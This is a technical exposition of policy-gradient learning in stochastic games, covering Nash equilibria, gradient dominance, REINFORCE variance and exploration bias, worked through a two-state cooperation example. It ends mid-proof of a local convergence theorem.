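# Learning in Stochastic Games from Exact and Noisy Policy Gradients

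## Stochastic games, policy gradients and Nash equilibrium

A stochastic game is a model of several players who act repeatedly. Their joint choices determine what each player earns now and influence which state they all face next. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953, and it has become the standard setting for multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. A player often has to choose between a good reward now and a move that leads to a better state later, while the other players weigh the same choice.

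Policy gradient methods are one way to learn in such a game. A player keeps a table of probabilities, one for each action in each state, and plays with it for a while. It then shifts the table in the direction that would raise its own expected reward fastest, which is the policy gradient. With one player this is ordinary gradient ascent, but with several, each player's updates change the others' gradients, and there is no general reason to expect the process to converge. The usual benchmark for a good outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player gains by changing its own policy alone. Whether the players reach one depends on the game, on their starting policies and on how accurately each player knows its gradient, which it often has to estimate.

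### The game

The set-up follows *On the Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to Nash Equilibria* (Giannou, Lotidis et al., 2022). There are finitely many players and states, and each player i has finitely many actions. At each step, all players see the current state s and choose their actions at the same time. Player i then receives a reward R_i(s, a) between −1 and 1, where a is the joint action. With some positive probability the game stops. Otherwise it moves to a new state, drawn from a distribution that also depends on s and a. One run from start to stop is an episode, and each episode begins in a state drawn from a fixed distribution ρ.

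Random stopping keeps total rewards finite. If the chance of stopping is at least ζ at every step, an episode lasts at most 1/ζ steps on average. Many authors instead let play run forever and discount later rewards. The two approaches are equivalent when the chance of continuing is the same everywhere, because a reward t steps ahead counts only if the game lasts that long. A continuation probability of 0.8 then has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.8.

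A policy π_i gives player i's probability π_i(a|s) of choosing action a in state s. It depends only on the current state, not on earlier play. A profile π consists of all players' policies. The value V_i,s(π) is player i's expected total reward from state s until the episode ends when everyone follows π, and V_i(π) is the average of these values over the starting distribution ρ.

In a small example of these definitions, two players each choose C (cooperate) or D (defect), and there are two states, G (good) and B (bad). Episodes start in either state with equal probability, and play continues after each step with probability 0.8.

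| | Both play C | One plays D, one plays C | Both play D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards in G | 0.7 each | 1 to the defector, 0 to the other | 0.2 each |
| Rewards in B | 0 each | 0.1 to the defector, 0 to the other | 0.1 each |
| Next state, if play continues | G | B | B |

Played once, G is a prisoner's dilemma because D earns more than C whatever the other player does, yet both players do better under mutual C than under mutual D. The stochastic game differs from the one-off game in that only mutual C leads to G, as the last row shows. In *Gradient play in stochastic games*, Zhang, Ren and Li (2021) ran gradient learning on a closely related game, in which the state is a noisy record of whether both players cooperated at the previous step.

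### The gradient and the update

Write v_i(π) for the derivatives of V_i(π) with respect to player i's own action probabilities, with the other players' policies held fixed, and v(π) for the collection of all players' gradients. Two quantities determine it. One is d_π(s), the expected number of visits to state s in an episode. The other is the average action value Q̄_i(s, a): what player i can expect in total if it takes action a in state s now, the others draw their actions from their policies, and everyone follows π afterwards. The gradient is their product:

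∂V_i/∂π_i(a|s) = d_π(s) · Q̄_i(s, a)

This follows from the product rule. The value of a state s is the sum, over player i's actions a, of π_i(a|s) times Q̄_i(s, a). Differentiating the probabilities gives Q̄_i. Differentiating Q̄_i gives only the effect on the value of the next state, because the immediate reward for a given action does not depend on player i's probabilities. The same split applies to the next state, and so on until the game stops. Each visit to s adds one copy of Q̄_i(s, a), so the derivative is Q̄_i(s, a) times the expected number of visits to s.

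Suppose both players in the example choose C or D with equal probability in both states. Their values are then 1.1 in G and 0.675 in B, and an episode contains on average 1.5 visits to G and 3.5 to B. In G, C is worth 1.06 and D is worth 1.14. In B, C is worth 0.71 and D is worth 0.64, because C gives a reasonable chance of getting back to G. Each gradient component is the action's value multiplied by the average number of visits to the state, so the component for D is larger by 0.12 in G and the component for C is larger by 0.245 in B. A player who follows its gradient from here will defect slightly more in G and cooperate slightly more in B.

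Only these differences matter, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. A raw gradient step would break that rule, and it could also push a probability below zero. Projected gradient ascent therefore takes the step and then moves to the nearest valid policy:

π_{n+1} = proj(π_n + γ_n v(π_n))

Here n counts episodes, γ_n is the step size and proj is the projection. A player that cannot compute v(π_n) uses an estimate instead. With two actions, the update changes the probability of C by half the step size times the difference between the two gradient components, with the result cut off at 0 and 1. Starting from the coin-tossing profile, one update with step size 0.1 moves the probability of C from 0.5 to 0.494 in G and to about 0.512 in B.

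### Why a stationary policy is a Nash policy

A profile π⋆ is a Nash policy if V_i(π⋆) is at least V_i(π_i, π⋆_−i) for every player i and every alternative policy π_i, where π⋆_−i stands for the policies of everyone else. It is first-order stationary if

⟨v(π⋆), π − π⋆⟩ ≤ 0 for every profile π,

where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up. In words, no player can raise its value, to first order, by moving a little way towards some other policy. Stationary profiles are exactly the ones that projected gradient ascent leaves where they are.

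Every Nash policy is stationary, since a player who could gain from a small move would have a profitable deviation. The converse, that every stationary policy is Nash, is surprising because stationarity only rules out gains from small moves. It is false in general for games with continuous choices. Zhang, Ren and Li cite earlier work showing that gradient dynamics in such games can have stationary points, even local maxima, that are not Nash equilibria. A concavity argument doesn't help either, because a player's value need not be concave in their own policy. Suppose one player in the example always plays C, and the other plays C in B and defects in G with probability x. The second player's value is 0.9(0.7 + 0.3x)/(0.2 + 0.16x), which is strictly convex in x.

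What rescues the converse is a property called gradient dominance. For any profile π and any deviation π'_i by player i,

V_i(π'_i, π_−i) − V_i(π) ≤ C · max ⟨v_i(π), π̄_i − π_i⟩,

where the maximum runs over all policies π̄_i of player i and C is the mismatch coefficient, the largest ratio between the expected visits to a state under one profile and under another. So the gain from any deviation, however large, is at most a constant times the best gain that the gradient at π predicts. The proof takes four steps.

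1. Define the advantage of an action as its average action value minus the value of the state. The gain from the deviation equals the sum over states of the visits under the new profile times the average advantage, under the old profile, of the actions that π'_i picks. This is an exact identity.
2. In each state, replace that average by the largest advantage of any action. The largest advantage is never negative, since the advantages average to zero under the player's current policy.
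3. Replace the visits under the new profile by C times the visits under the old one.
4. By the gradient formula, visits under the old profile times the largest advantage, summed over states, is exactly the maximum on the right-hand side.

At a stationary profile that maximum is zero, so no player can gain by deviating alone, and the profile is a Nash equilibrium. More generally, if the gain predicted by the gradient is at most ε for every player, no player can gain more than Cε by deviating alone. The largest gain any player can actually get this way is the Nash gap, the usual measure of how far a profile is from equilibrium.

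In the example, each state receives between 0.5 and 4.5 expected visits whatever the players do, so the constant C is 9. At the coin-tossing profile, the largest gain predicted from the gradient is 0.1825, for a player who switches to playing D in G and C in B. This switch is also the player's best option, and its true gain is about 0.184. The true gain slightly exceeds the prediction, so a constant above 1 is needed, but the guaranteed bound of 9 × 0.1825 ≈ 1.64 is very loose here.

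The theorem's one real assumption is that every state has a positive chance of being visited under every profile. Step 3 needs this because it divides by the visits under the old profile. A variant of the example shows what goes wrong without it. Let mutual C in G give each player 0.5 instead of 0.7, and let every episode start in G. Player 2 plays C everywhere, while player 1 plays C in G and D in B. Play never leaves G, so each player's value is 2.5 and all gradient components for B are zero. In G the gradient favours C for both players. Defecting there would be worth only 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.4 to player 1, who would then play D in B until the game stopped. The profile is therefore stationary, but player 1 could do better by playing D in G and C in B. Player 1 would then collect 1 on every visit to G and return there through B each time, for a value of 1/(1 − 0.64), or about 2.78. The gradient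 misses this deviation because it requires changes in both states, and the components for B are zero when play never reaches B. If half the episodes start in B instead, B gets 2.5 expected visits, and playing C there is worth 2.0 to player 1, compared with 0.5 for D. Player 1's gradient component for C in B then exceeds the one for D by 2.5 × 1.5 = 3.75, so the profile is no longer stationary.

The assumption holds if the starting distribution gives every state a positive probability. The starting distribution affects the gradient only through the number of visits to each state. As long as these numbers are positive, the best actions in each state stay the same, so a profile that is Nash for one full-support starting distribution is Nash for all of them. Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Convex Markov Games and Beyond*, proved this for a much wider class of games, in which a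 player's utility need not be a sum of rewards and can depend, for instance, on how evenly the player explores.

They also used the equivalence to give a short proof that an equilibrium exists. Projected gradient ascent with exact gradients is a continuous map from the closed, bounded and convex set of profiles to itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some profile unchanged. That profile is stationary, hence Nash. Arlington Fink's 1964 existence proof for ordinary stochastic games relied on Kakutani's theorem, which requires convex sets of best replies, but in the wider class those sets are not convex. *A Payoff-Based Policy Gradient Method in Stochastic Games with Long-Run Average Payoffs* (2024) derives gradient dominance, and with it the same equivalence, for players who care about their average reward per step over an endless game.

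This implies that if gradient ascent reaches a stationary policy, that policy is a Nash equilibrium, but it does not guarantee that gradient ascent will reach one.

### Stable, second-order stationary and strict equilibria

Stationarity is a condition on the gradient at the equilibrium itself. Learners, however, are almost always somewhere else, so the gradients at nearby profiles matter more. Giannou and colleagues single out three kinds of Nash policy according to how firmly the nearby gradients point back. Write ‖π − π⋆‖ for the ordinary Euclidean distance between two profiles, and let μ be some positive constant. For every profile π ≠ π⋆ close enough to the equilibrium π⋆:

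- π⋆ is **stable** if ⟨v(π), π − π⋆⟩ < 0.
- π⋆ is **second-order stationary** if ⟨v(π), π − π⋆⟩ ≤ −μ‖π − π⋆‖².
- π⋆ is **strict** if ⟨v(π), π − π⋆⟩ ≤ −μ‖π − π⋆‖.

A negative product means that a small step along the gradient brings the players closer to π⋆. At a strict equilibrium, the part of the gradient that points towards π⋆ has size at least μ, however close the players get. At a second-order stationary equilibrium, this part may shrink in proportion to the distance, and stability alone guarantees no minimum size. These differences determine which equilibria attract learners and how quickly. Since a distance below 1 is larger than its square, every strict equilibrium is second-order stationary, and every second-order stationary equilibrium is stable.

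Strict equilibria are deterministic, meaning that each player picks one action with certainty in every state. If a player mixed two actions at an equilibrium, both would have the same average action value, and the player could switch entirely to either without lowering its payoff, so the equilibrium would not be strict. Zhang, Ren and Li call an equilibrium strict if every deviation by a single player lowers that player's payoff, and prove that every action other than the chosen one then has a negative advantage in every state. Conversely, a deterministic Nash policy is strict unless some player has an exact tie between its chosen action and another one, and almost any small change in the rewards removes such ties.

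The middle category may be small. Giannou and colleagues remark that it is hard to construct a game with an equilibrium that satisfies the quadratic bound but not the linear one, though they know of no argument that rules out such a game.

### The equilibria of the example

Suppose both players always play C. In G each earns 0.7 and stays in G for as long as the game lasts, so the value of G satisfies V = 0.7 + 0.8V, which gives 3.5. In B each earns nothing and moves to G with probability 0.8, so the value of B is 0.8 × 3.5 = 2.8. A single defection in G earns 1 and leads to B, for a total of 1 + 0.8 × 2.8 = 3.24, which is less than 3.5. A single defection in B gives 0.1 + 0.8 × 2.8 = 2.34, which is less than 2.8.

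If both players always play D, each earns 0.1 per step in B and the game stays there, so B is worth 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 and G is worth 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. A player who cooperates once, from either state, earns nothing at that step and moves the game to B, for a total of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

The expected number of visits to each state follows from the starting distribution and the average episode length of five steps. Under always-C, the players visit B only when they start there, so the expected number of visits is 0.5 for B and 4.5 for G. Under always-D, it is 4.5 for B and 0.5 for G.

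| Profile | State | Expected visits | Worth of C | Worth of D | Gradient gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-C | G | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.24 | 1.17 towards C |
| Always-C | B | 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.34 | 0.23 towards C |
| Always-D | G | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.10 towards D |
| Always-D | B | 4.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 towards D |

In every row the gradient component is larger for the action that the players already use, so both profiles are stationary. Since every state is visited, both are Nash equilibria, and they are strict because there are no ties. Expected rewards over an episode confirm this. Against an opponent who always cooperates, a player earns 3.15 with always-C, 2.5 by defecting only in G, 2.0 by defecting only in B and 0.95 with always-D. Checking these four policies is enough because some deterministic policy is always a best reply to a fixed opponent. Against an opponent who always defects,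 always-D earns 0.55 and the best of the other three earns 0.45.

The smallest gap in each profile limits how large μ can be in the definition of strictness. Moving probability x from one action to the other changes the policy by a distance of √2·x, so the linear bound holds near always-C for any μ below 0.23/√2 ≈ 0.16, and near always-D for any μ below about 0.07.

Always-C also shows why the definitions above use inequalities on nearby gradients. Giannou and colleagues introduce second-order stationarity through the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of v at π⋆, and require (π − π⋆)ᵀ Jac(π⋆) (π − π⋆) to be negative for every other profile π. They derive the quadratic bound from that condition, but the condition can fail at a strict equilibrium. If one player at always-C starts to defect in G with probability x, the Jacobian expression is positive, about 1.87x². The gradient still points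 back to C, since the first-order loss of 1.17x outweighs the curvature when x is small. Taken literally, the Jacobian condition would exclude always-C from a class that should contain every strict equilibrium.

Always-D is also strict, although it gives each player only 0.55 per episode, compared with 3.15 under always-C. Strictness measures how firmly the gradients hold players at an equilibrium, not how much they earn there. In a third strict equilibrium, both players cooperate in G and defect in B, so the state records whether cooperation has broken down. The value of G is 3.5, as under always-C, but an episode that starts in B stays there and is worth only 0.5.

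## What the agents observe and how a gradient is estimated from it

The gradient calculations in the two-state example used the full table of rewards and transitions and both players' policies. A player in the middle of a game seldom has all of this information, so it updates its policy with an estimate v̂_n instead of the true gradient v(π_n). The estimate can be wrong in two ways, which have very different consequences.

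### Bias and noise

Giannou and colleagues split the estimate in episode n into three parts:

v̂_n = v(π_n) + U_n + b_n

The bias b_n is the expected gradient estimate in episode n under the current policies, minus the true gradient. The noise U_n is the rest of the estimate's error, and it averages to zero. B_n bounds the length of b_n, and σ_n bounds the standard deviation of U_n. Giannou and colleagues require B_n to shrink like 1/n^ℓ_b for some positive exponent ℓ_b, but they let σ_n grow like n^ℓ_σ.

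The two bounds are treated differently because random errors partly cancel while systematic errors accumulate. Over n updates with equal steps, the sum of independent random errors grows like √n, while the sum of a constant bias grows like n. Smaller steps reduce the effect of noise relative to that of the gradient, but not the relative effect of bias, because they scale the bias and the gradient equally.

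The always-D equilibrium shows how bias and noise differ. In state G, the gradient component for D exceeds the one for C by only 0.10. If the estimate has a constant bias that adds 0.11 to the component for C, the average update near the equilibrium favours C, and the players drift away however small their steps are. Zero-mean noise, even fifty times larger than the gap, leaves the average update pointing towards D, and over enough small steps the players move that way. A constant bias below 0.10 would do no harm here, but players don't know the gap in advance. At an equilibrium where the gradient is zero, any constant bias moves the point at which learning settles.

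### Three kinds of feedback

Giannou and colleagues treat three models of what the agents learn from an episode, and each has its own values for the two bounds.

| Feedback | What the agent needs | Bias bound B_n | Noise bound σ_n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | Its rewards, the transition probabilities and everyone's current policies | 0 | 0 |
| Stochastic gradient | A source of gradients that are right on average | 0 | Constant |
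| Reward-only, with exploration rate ε_n | The states, its own actions and its own rewards | Order ε_n | Order 1/√ε_n |

With exact-gradient feedback, the agent computes the gradient by multiplying expected visits by average action values, as in the previous section. Play within each episode is still random, but the sequence of policies is deterministic. The agent must know the other players' policies, which is a severe requirement because those policies change after every episode.

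Stochastic-gradient feedback is easiest to understand in a game with a single step. *Survival of the strictest* (Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos, 2021) describes players who find out after each round what each of their actions would have earned against the actions the others took. A commuter with a navigation app is in roughly this position, because the app shows how long the other routes would have taken that morning. The payoffs are noisy because they depend on one random draw of the other players' actions, but they are correct on average. This feedback is harder to provide in a game with many steps, because the agent would need to know what would have followed from each untried action.

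Agents need to know the least when they observe only their own rewards. They don't need to know the rules of the game, what the other agents did, or how many others there are. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) also limits memory in this setting, allowing each player to store only a constant number of past trajectories and parameter vectors. Without this limit, players could defeat the purpose of independent learning while still technically meeting its definition. They could use their actions as a code to share enough information to reconstruct the whole game, then solve it privately.

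### The REINFORCE estimator

An agent with reward-only feedback must estimate its gradient from the states, actions and rewards of one episode. The standard method is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Its derivation takes four steps.

1. Write τ for a trajectory, the full record of states and actions in an episode, and R_i(τ) for player i's total reward in it. Player i's value is the sum over all trajectories of P(τ)·R_i(τ), where P(τ) is the probability of the trajectory. Only P(τ) depends on the policies.
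2. The derivative of P(τ) equals P(τ) times the derivative of log P(τ). The gradient of the value is therefore the average, over trajectories, of R_i(τ) times the gradient of log P(τ).
3. P(τ) is a product of the starting probability, the transition probabilities and all players' action probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and only the terms log π_i(a_t|s_t) depend on player i's policy. The unknown transitions and the other players' policies drop out.
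4. What remains is the average of R_i(τ) times the summed gradients of log π_i(a_t|s_t). A single episode gives one sample of this quantity, and the agent uses that sample as its estimate.

The derivative of log π_i(a|s) with respect to π_i(a|s) is 1/π_i(a|s). The component of the gradient estimate for action a in state s is therefore the total reward of the episode, times the number of times the player chose a in s, divided by π_i(a|s).

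In one episode of the two-state game, both players choose C or D with probability 0.5 each time. Player 1 cooperates in G and earns 0.7, defects in G against a cooperator and earns 1, then defects in B and earns 0.1, and the game stops. The total is 1.8, so the gradient estimate is 1.8/0.5 = 3.6 for each of C in G, D in G and D in B, and 0 for C in B. In B, the estimate is therefore 3.6 higher for D than for C, whereas the true gradient is 0.245 higher for C.

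Giannou and colleagues state that the average of the estimate is v(π). This is true of the differences between actions, which are all that the projected update uses, but the individual components can differ from v(π). At the coin-tossing profile, the REINFORCE estimates for C and D in state B average 5.115 and 4.87, while expected visits times action values gives 2.485 and 2.24. The gap between C and D is 0.245 in both cases. The components differ because REINFORCE multiplies by the reward of the whole episode, including rewards the player earned before reaching B. Those earlier rewards add the same amount to the average for every action in the state, and the projection removes any common amount.

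The argument also holds only if every action has a positive probability. A player never tries an action with probability zero, so the estimate for that action is always zero, whatever the action is worth.

### How large the noise is

The variance of an estimate is at most the average of its squared length. Giannou and colleagues bound this average for REINFORCE as follows, where L is the number of steps in the episode, A is the number of actions and κ is the smallest probability in the player's policy.

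1. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the total reward is at most L in size.
2. The summed log-gradient has L terms, and the term for step t has length 1/π(a_t|s_t). The squared length of a sum of L vectors is at most L times the sum of their squared lengths.
3. The squared length of the estimate is therefore at most L³ times the sum over steps of 1/π(a_t|s_t)².
4. The player takes action a with probability π(a|s), so the average of 1/π(a|s)² over its choice is the sum of 1/π(a|s) over the actions, which is at most A/κ.
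5. Summing over L steps gives an average of at most (A/κ) times the mean of L⁴. If the game stops with probability at least ζ at every step, the mean of L⁴ is at most 24/ζ⁴.

The variance of the gradient estimate is at most 24A/(κζ⁴). The factor of 24 is 4!, which comes from the fourth moment of a random stopping time. Doubling the average length of an episode multiplies the bound by sixteen.

A one-step game isolates the role of κ. Suppose a player faces a fixed opponent and has two actions, with rewards 1 and 0.5. For an action with reward r that the player takes with probability p, the estimate is r/p when the player takes it and 0 otherwise. This estimate has mean r and variance r²(1/p − 1). If the player takes the better action with probability 0.9 and the worse with probability 0.1, the two variances are 0.11 and 2.25, for a total of 2.36. With probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, they are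 0.01 and 24.75, for a total of 24.76, nearly all of it from the action the player rarely takes.

This noise can undo learning. At probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, the estimate for the worse action is 0 in 99 episodes out of 100 and 50 in the remaining one. With a step size of 0.1, that one episode would raise the probability of the worse action by 2.5, but the projection caps it at 1. The player then never samples the better action again, so its estimate for that action stays at zero and it never switches back.

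Strict equilibria are deterministic, so a learner that approaches one has to pass through this region, and the noise grows as its policy nears the equilibrium.

In games with several steps, the bound is usually far above the true variance. At the coin-tossing profile of the two-state game, A is 2, κ is 0.5 and ζ is 0.2, so the bound is 60,000. The policy in state B moves according to the gap between the components for C and D, and the estimate of that gap has a variance of about 51. The standard deviation is still 7.2, while the true gap is 0.245, so the player would have to average about 850 episodes just to bring the standard deviation down to the size of the gap.

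### Exploration caps the noise and adds bias

The usual remedy is to keep every action's probability away from zero. In the ε-greedy scheme, an agent with policy π_n follows it with probability 1 − ε_n and picks an action uniformly at random with probability ε_n. Every action then has a probability of at least ε_n/A, and the variance bound becomes 24A²/(ε_n·ζ⁴). Daskalakis and colleagues had derived this bound earlier for two-player games.

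The estimate is now biased, because REINFORCE estimates the gradient at the profile the players execute, while the update applies it to π_n. Giannou and colleagues bound this bias by showing that the gradient cannot change quickly between nearby profiles. With N players and S states, the bias is at most G·ε_n, where G = 3N·A^(3/2)·√S/ζ³.

In a one-step game, the bias comes only from the other players' exploration, because a player's gradient lists what each of its actions earns against the others and doesn't depend on its own probabilities. For example, if state G is played as a one-off prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who always cooperates, defecting earns 0.3 more than cooperating. If the opponent explores at rate ε, it defects with probability ε/2, and the advantage of defecting falls to 0.3 − 0.05ε. Against a fixed opponent there is no bias, and the player's own exploration only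 helps.

With more than one state, a player's own exploration matters too, because it changes which states the game visits and what later play is worth. The table below shows the trade-off between the gaps and the variance. The gaps are between C and D at the always-C equilibrium of the two-state game when both players explore. The variance is from the one-step game above, for a player whose policy always takes the action worth 1.

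| Exploration rate | Gap in G | Gap in B | One-step variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.17 | 0.23 | No valid estimate |
| 0.01 | 1.14 | 0.25 | 49.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 4.8 |

A tenfold increase in exploration cuts the variance by a factor of about ten and multiplies the bias by a little under ten. The bias is far below its theoretical limit, which is 300 for ε = 0.1 in this game, and it depends on the equilibrium. At always-D, exploration at rate 0.1 changes the gaps by no more than about 0.025, since a stray cooperative move hardly affects what follows. At always-C, a stray defection sends the game to B, and the players visit B 0.89 times per episode instead of 0.5.

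Daskalakis and colleagues build exploration into the policy itself and differentiate with respect to the part that the player controls. The gradient estimate is then unbiased, but the gradient dominance inequality gains an error term proportional to ε. Zhang, Ren and Li, in *Gradient play in stochastic games*, project each update onto the set of policies that give every action at least a minimum probability. Raising this minimum reduces the number of samples needed for each gradient but leaves a larger Nash gap at the end. Giannou and colleagues let ε_n go to zero, so the final profile can be an exact equilibrium. The appropriate rate depends on the step size.

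### Other ways to reduce the noise

The simplest alternative is for all players to hold their policies fixed for K episodes and then average their estimates. This reduces the variance by a factor of K but does not change the bias, and each update takes K episodes.

An agent can also get a less noisy estimate from each episode. An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, so the agent can multiply each log-gradient by the total reward from that step onwards instead of the whole episode's. It can then subtract a baseline, a number that depends on the state but not on the action. On average, a baseline shifts the gradient entries for all actions in a state by the same amount, and the projection removes this shift. The natural baseline is the value of the state, so that the estimate reflects how much better or worse the rewards were than expected.

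For the gap between C and D in state B, at the coin-tossing profile, the effect of these changes is as follows.

| Estimator | Variance of the estimated gap | Episodes until the standard deviation equals the true gap |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with the total reward | 51.3 | 854 |
| Only rewards from the action onwards | 16.8 | 280 |
| The same, minus the value of the state | 10.7 | 178 |

Neither change introduces bias, but exploration is still needed. In the one-step game with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, the value of the state is 0.995. Subtracting it lowers the variance only from 24.76 to 24.26, because the rare action's reward is still far from the average and the estimator still divides by its probability of 0.01.

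The table uses the exact value, which a player with reward-only feedback would have to learn. Many practical methods go further and replace the sampled reward with the prediction of a learned value function, called a critic. This removes much of the randomness in what happens after the action, but any error in the critic biases the gradient. Other players make the problem worse because the critic learns from past episodes, and by the time it is accurate, they may have changed their policies.

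Zhang, Ren and Li estimate a small model instead. While the other players keep their policies fixed, player i faces an ordinary one-player decision problem, in which the others' behaviour is just part of the environment. They call this the averaged decision process. The agent proceeds in three steps:

1. It plays one long run and records how often each of its actions in each state led to each next state, and what it earned on average.
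2. It solves a system of linear equations for the average action values that these frequencies imply, and another for the expected visits to each state.
3. It multiplies the two, as in the exact gradient formula.

Against a coin-tossing opponent in the two-state game, the agent would find that, when play continues, C leads to G half the time and D never does. Its average rewards would be 0.35 for C and 0.6 for D in G, and 0 for C and 0.1 for D in B. Solving the equations gives values of 1.06 for C and 1.14 for D in G, and 0.71 for C and 0.64 for D in B, matching the exact calculation.

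The method uses every transition in the run and doesn't require the agent to see the others' actions. The estimate is biased for any finite run, because the solution depends nonlinearly on the frequencies, but the bias shrinks as the run gets longer. Unlike REINFORCE, the method requires the agent to know the starting distribution and the discount factor. It also requires every state to have at least a fixed chance of occurring after a certain number of steps, whatever the policies. The agent has to start counting again after each update, because a change in anyone else's policy changes the averaged process. A lone learner can reuse old transitions after it changes its policy, because its environment stays the same.

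Zhang, Ren and Li also question the common assumption that sampled gradients are unbiased. A 2021 analysis of potential games by Leonardos and colleagues relies on this condition, which Zhang, Ren and Li say is hard to meet in general. Cutting episodes short is one way to introduce bias. In the model with random stopping, each episode ends by itself and REINFORCE uses all of it. In the discounted model, play never ends, so the agent has to stop after some number of steps H and ignore the rest. With a discount factor of 0.8 and rewards between −1 and 1, the resulting error in a gradient component is at most 0.8^H·(5H + 25). This bound is 1.44 for H = 20, which is more than any of the gaps in the example, and 0.004 for H = 50. Running more episodes doesn't reduce this error, but running longer ones reduces it very quickly. H only needs to grow like the logarithm of n for the bias to shrink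 like a power of 1/n.

### More agents make the gradient noisier

The bound 24A/(κζ⁴) does not depend explicitly on the number of agents. It assumes that each agent's reward stays between −1 and 1, however many agents there are. But as the group grows, any one agent's effect on that reward usually shrinks or, if the reward sums everyone's contributions, the reward itself increases.

For example, in a one-round team game, each of N agents tosses a fair coin between C, which adds 1 to the team's reward, and D, which adds nothing. Every agent receives the total. The true gap in reward between C and D is 1 for each agent, but a REINFORCE estimate of that gap has a variance of N² + N − 1. Subtracting the average team reward of N/2 as a baseline reduces the variance to N − 1. The remaining variance comes entirely from the other agents' coins. If the agents receive the team's average instead of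 its total, the gap shrinks to 1/N and the standard deviation to √(N − 1)/N, so their ratio is unchanged. Either way, an agent in a team of 1,000 must average about 1,000 episodes before the standard deviation of its averaged estimate is as small as the effect of its own choice.

Ryan Lowe and colleagues made a starker version of this point in 2017, with agents who choose between two actions and receive a reward only when they coordinate. If all of them start out tossing coins, the chance that one estimate points the right way falls by half with each added agent. In 2021 Jakub Kuba and colleagues worked out how the other agents' choices contribute to the variance of one agent's gradient. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, summarise that result as

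variance ≈ own exploration + (N − 1) × noise per other agent,

which has the same form as the coin-tossing team. They also measured the growth in a one-step congestion game, in which each of N agents places one unit of demand on one of N resources and all share the cost of overload. They chose this game because its exact gradient is available for comparison. The variance of the standard estimator rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500 agents. That is a 640-fold increase for 300 times as many agents, somewhat faster than proportional growth.

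One way to reduce the noise is to work out what each agent contributed. In the coin-tossing team, an agent that could subtract exactly what the others added would have no noise left. Counterfactual baselines try to do this by comparing the outcome with what the agent's other actions would have produced, and value decomposition splits the team's value into a part for each agent. But the agents have to learn these contributions from the same shared reward, so Yang and Liu argue that the noise in each agent's signal still grows with N. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains a similar problem in widely used methods such as MAPPO, in which agents learn with the help of a shared critic. These methods update each agent with an estimate of how good the joint action was, so the other agents' contributions add variance.

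Yang and Liu's own method uses a model, available for many engineering systems, that prescribes an efficient state, such as a balanced load across servers. Each agent adds to its usual gradient a guidance term that measures whether its action moved the system towards that state. An agent affects only a few parts of the system, so the noise in this term doesn't grow with the number of agents, and its variance in the congestion game levelled off at about 2. In a simulated task, agents assigned jobs to servers. With 2 agents, the method did about as well as MAPPO. With 10 agents, it reached a reward of −9.7, against −29.4 for MAPPO, which trained for two and a half times as many episodes.

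Whether the variance is guaranteed to stay constant depends on the weight given to the guidance. The weight that minimises the variance approaches 1 as the team grows, so agents using it follow the engineering model almost entirely. At the weight of 0.9 that Yang and Liu use for large teams, the standard estimator still contributes 1 per cent of its variance, or about 57 in the congestion game with 1,500 agents. The guidance also deliberately biases the estimate. Yang and Liu prove that it leaves the stationary points of the team's objective unchanged, but only if moving towards the prescribed state always improves that objective. Players with conflicting rewards have no common objective for such a model to improve.

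Exploration bias also grows with the number of players N, since the constant G in the bound of Giannou and colleagues is proportional to N. If each of 50 players explores 1 per cent of the time, at least one of a given player's 49 opponents is exploring at 39 per cent of steps. The player's rewards at those steps depend partly on random choices that are not part of its opponents' policies.

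## Setting the step size and the exploration rate

An agent that learns from its own rewards has to choose a step size γ_n and an exploration rate ε_n for every episode. With large steps, noise in the gradient estimate can cause large, erratic changes in the policy, while steps that shrink too quickly can stop the policy before it has made much progress. Frequent exploration limits the noise but biases the estimate.

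Shrinking steps go back to Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro, who in 1951 studied how to find the point where an unknown function takes a given value when every measurement of the function is noisy. Their method adjusts its estimate of that point after each measurement, with step sizes such as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The sum of these step sizes grows without limit, so the search can cover any distance. The sum of their squares is about 1.64, so the accumulated noise has a limited total variance. Policy gradient learning in a game has the same two requirements, plus a third because its estimates can be biased.

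### The local convergence theorem

Giannou and colleagues use steps of the form γ_n = γ/(n+m)^p. The exponent p sets how fast the steps shrink, γ sets their scale, and a larger m makes the early steps smaller. The bias bound B_n shrinks like 1/n^ℓ_b and the noise bound σ_n grows at most like n^ℓ_σ, as in the previous section.

Let π⋆ be a stable Nash policy, so that the gradients at nearby profiles point back towards it. Suppose that p is greater than 1/2 and at most 1, and that

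p + ℓ_b > 1 and p − ℓ_σ > 1/2.

Then π⋆ has a neighbourhood from which players converge to π⋆ with probability at least 1 − δ, for any δ > 0, provided that γ is small enough, or m large enough, for that δ. The neighbourhood does not depend on δ.

The theorem covers the last iterate, meaning the policies the players are currently using. Many earlier guarantees, even for highly structured games, covered only the best policy reached during the run. That is enough for computing an equilibrium by simulation, but players who learn as they play have to use their current policy.

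### The proof

The proof tracks half the squared distance to the equilibrium, D_n = ½‖π_n − π⋆‖², which plays the role of an energy. The projection onto the set of policies never moves a point further from a valid policy, so D_{n+1} is at most ½‖π_n + γ_n v̂_n − π⋆‖². Expanding the square and splitting the estimate v̂_n into gradient, noise and bias gives

D_{n+1} ≤ D_n + γ_n⟨v(π_n), π_n − π⋆⟩ + γ_n⟨U_n, π_n − π⋆⟩ + γ_n·diam·B_n + ½γ_n²‖v̂_n‖²,

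where diam is the largest distance between any two profiles. Each episode therefore adds four terms to the energy:

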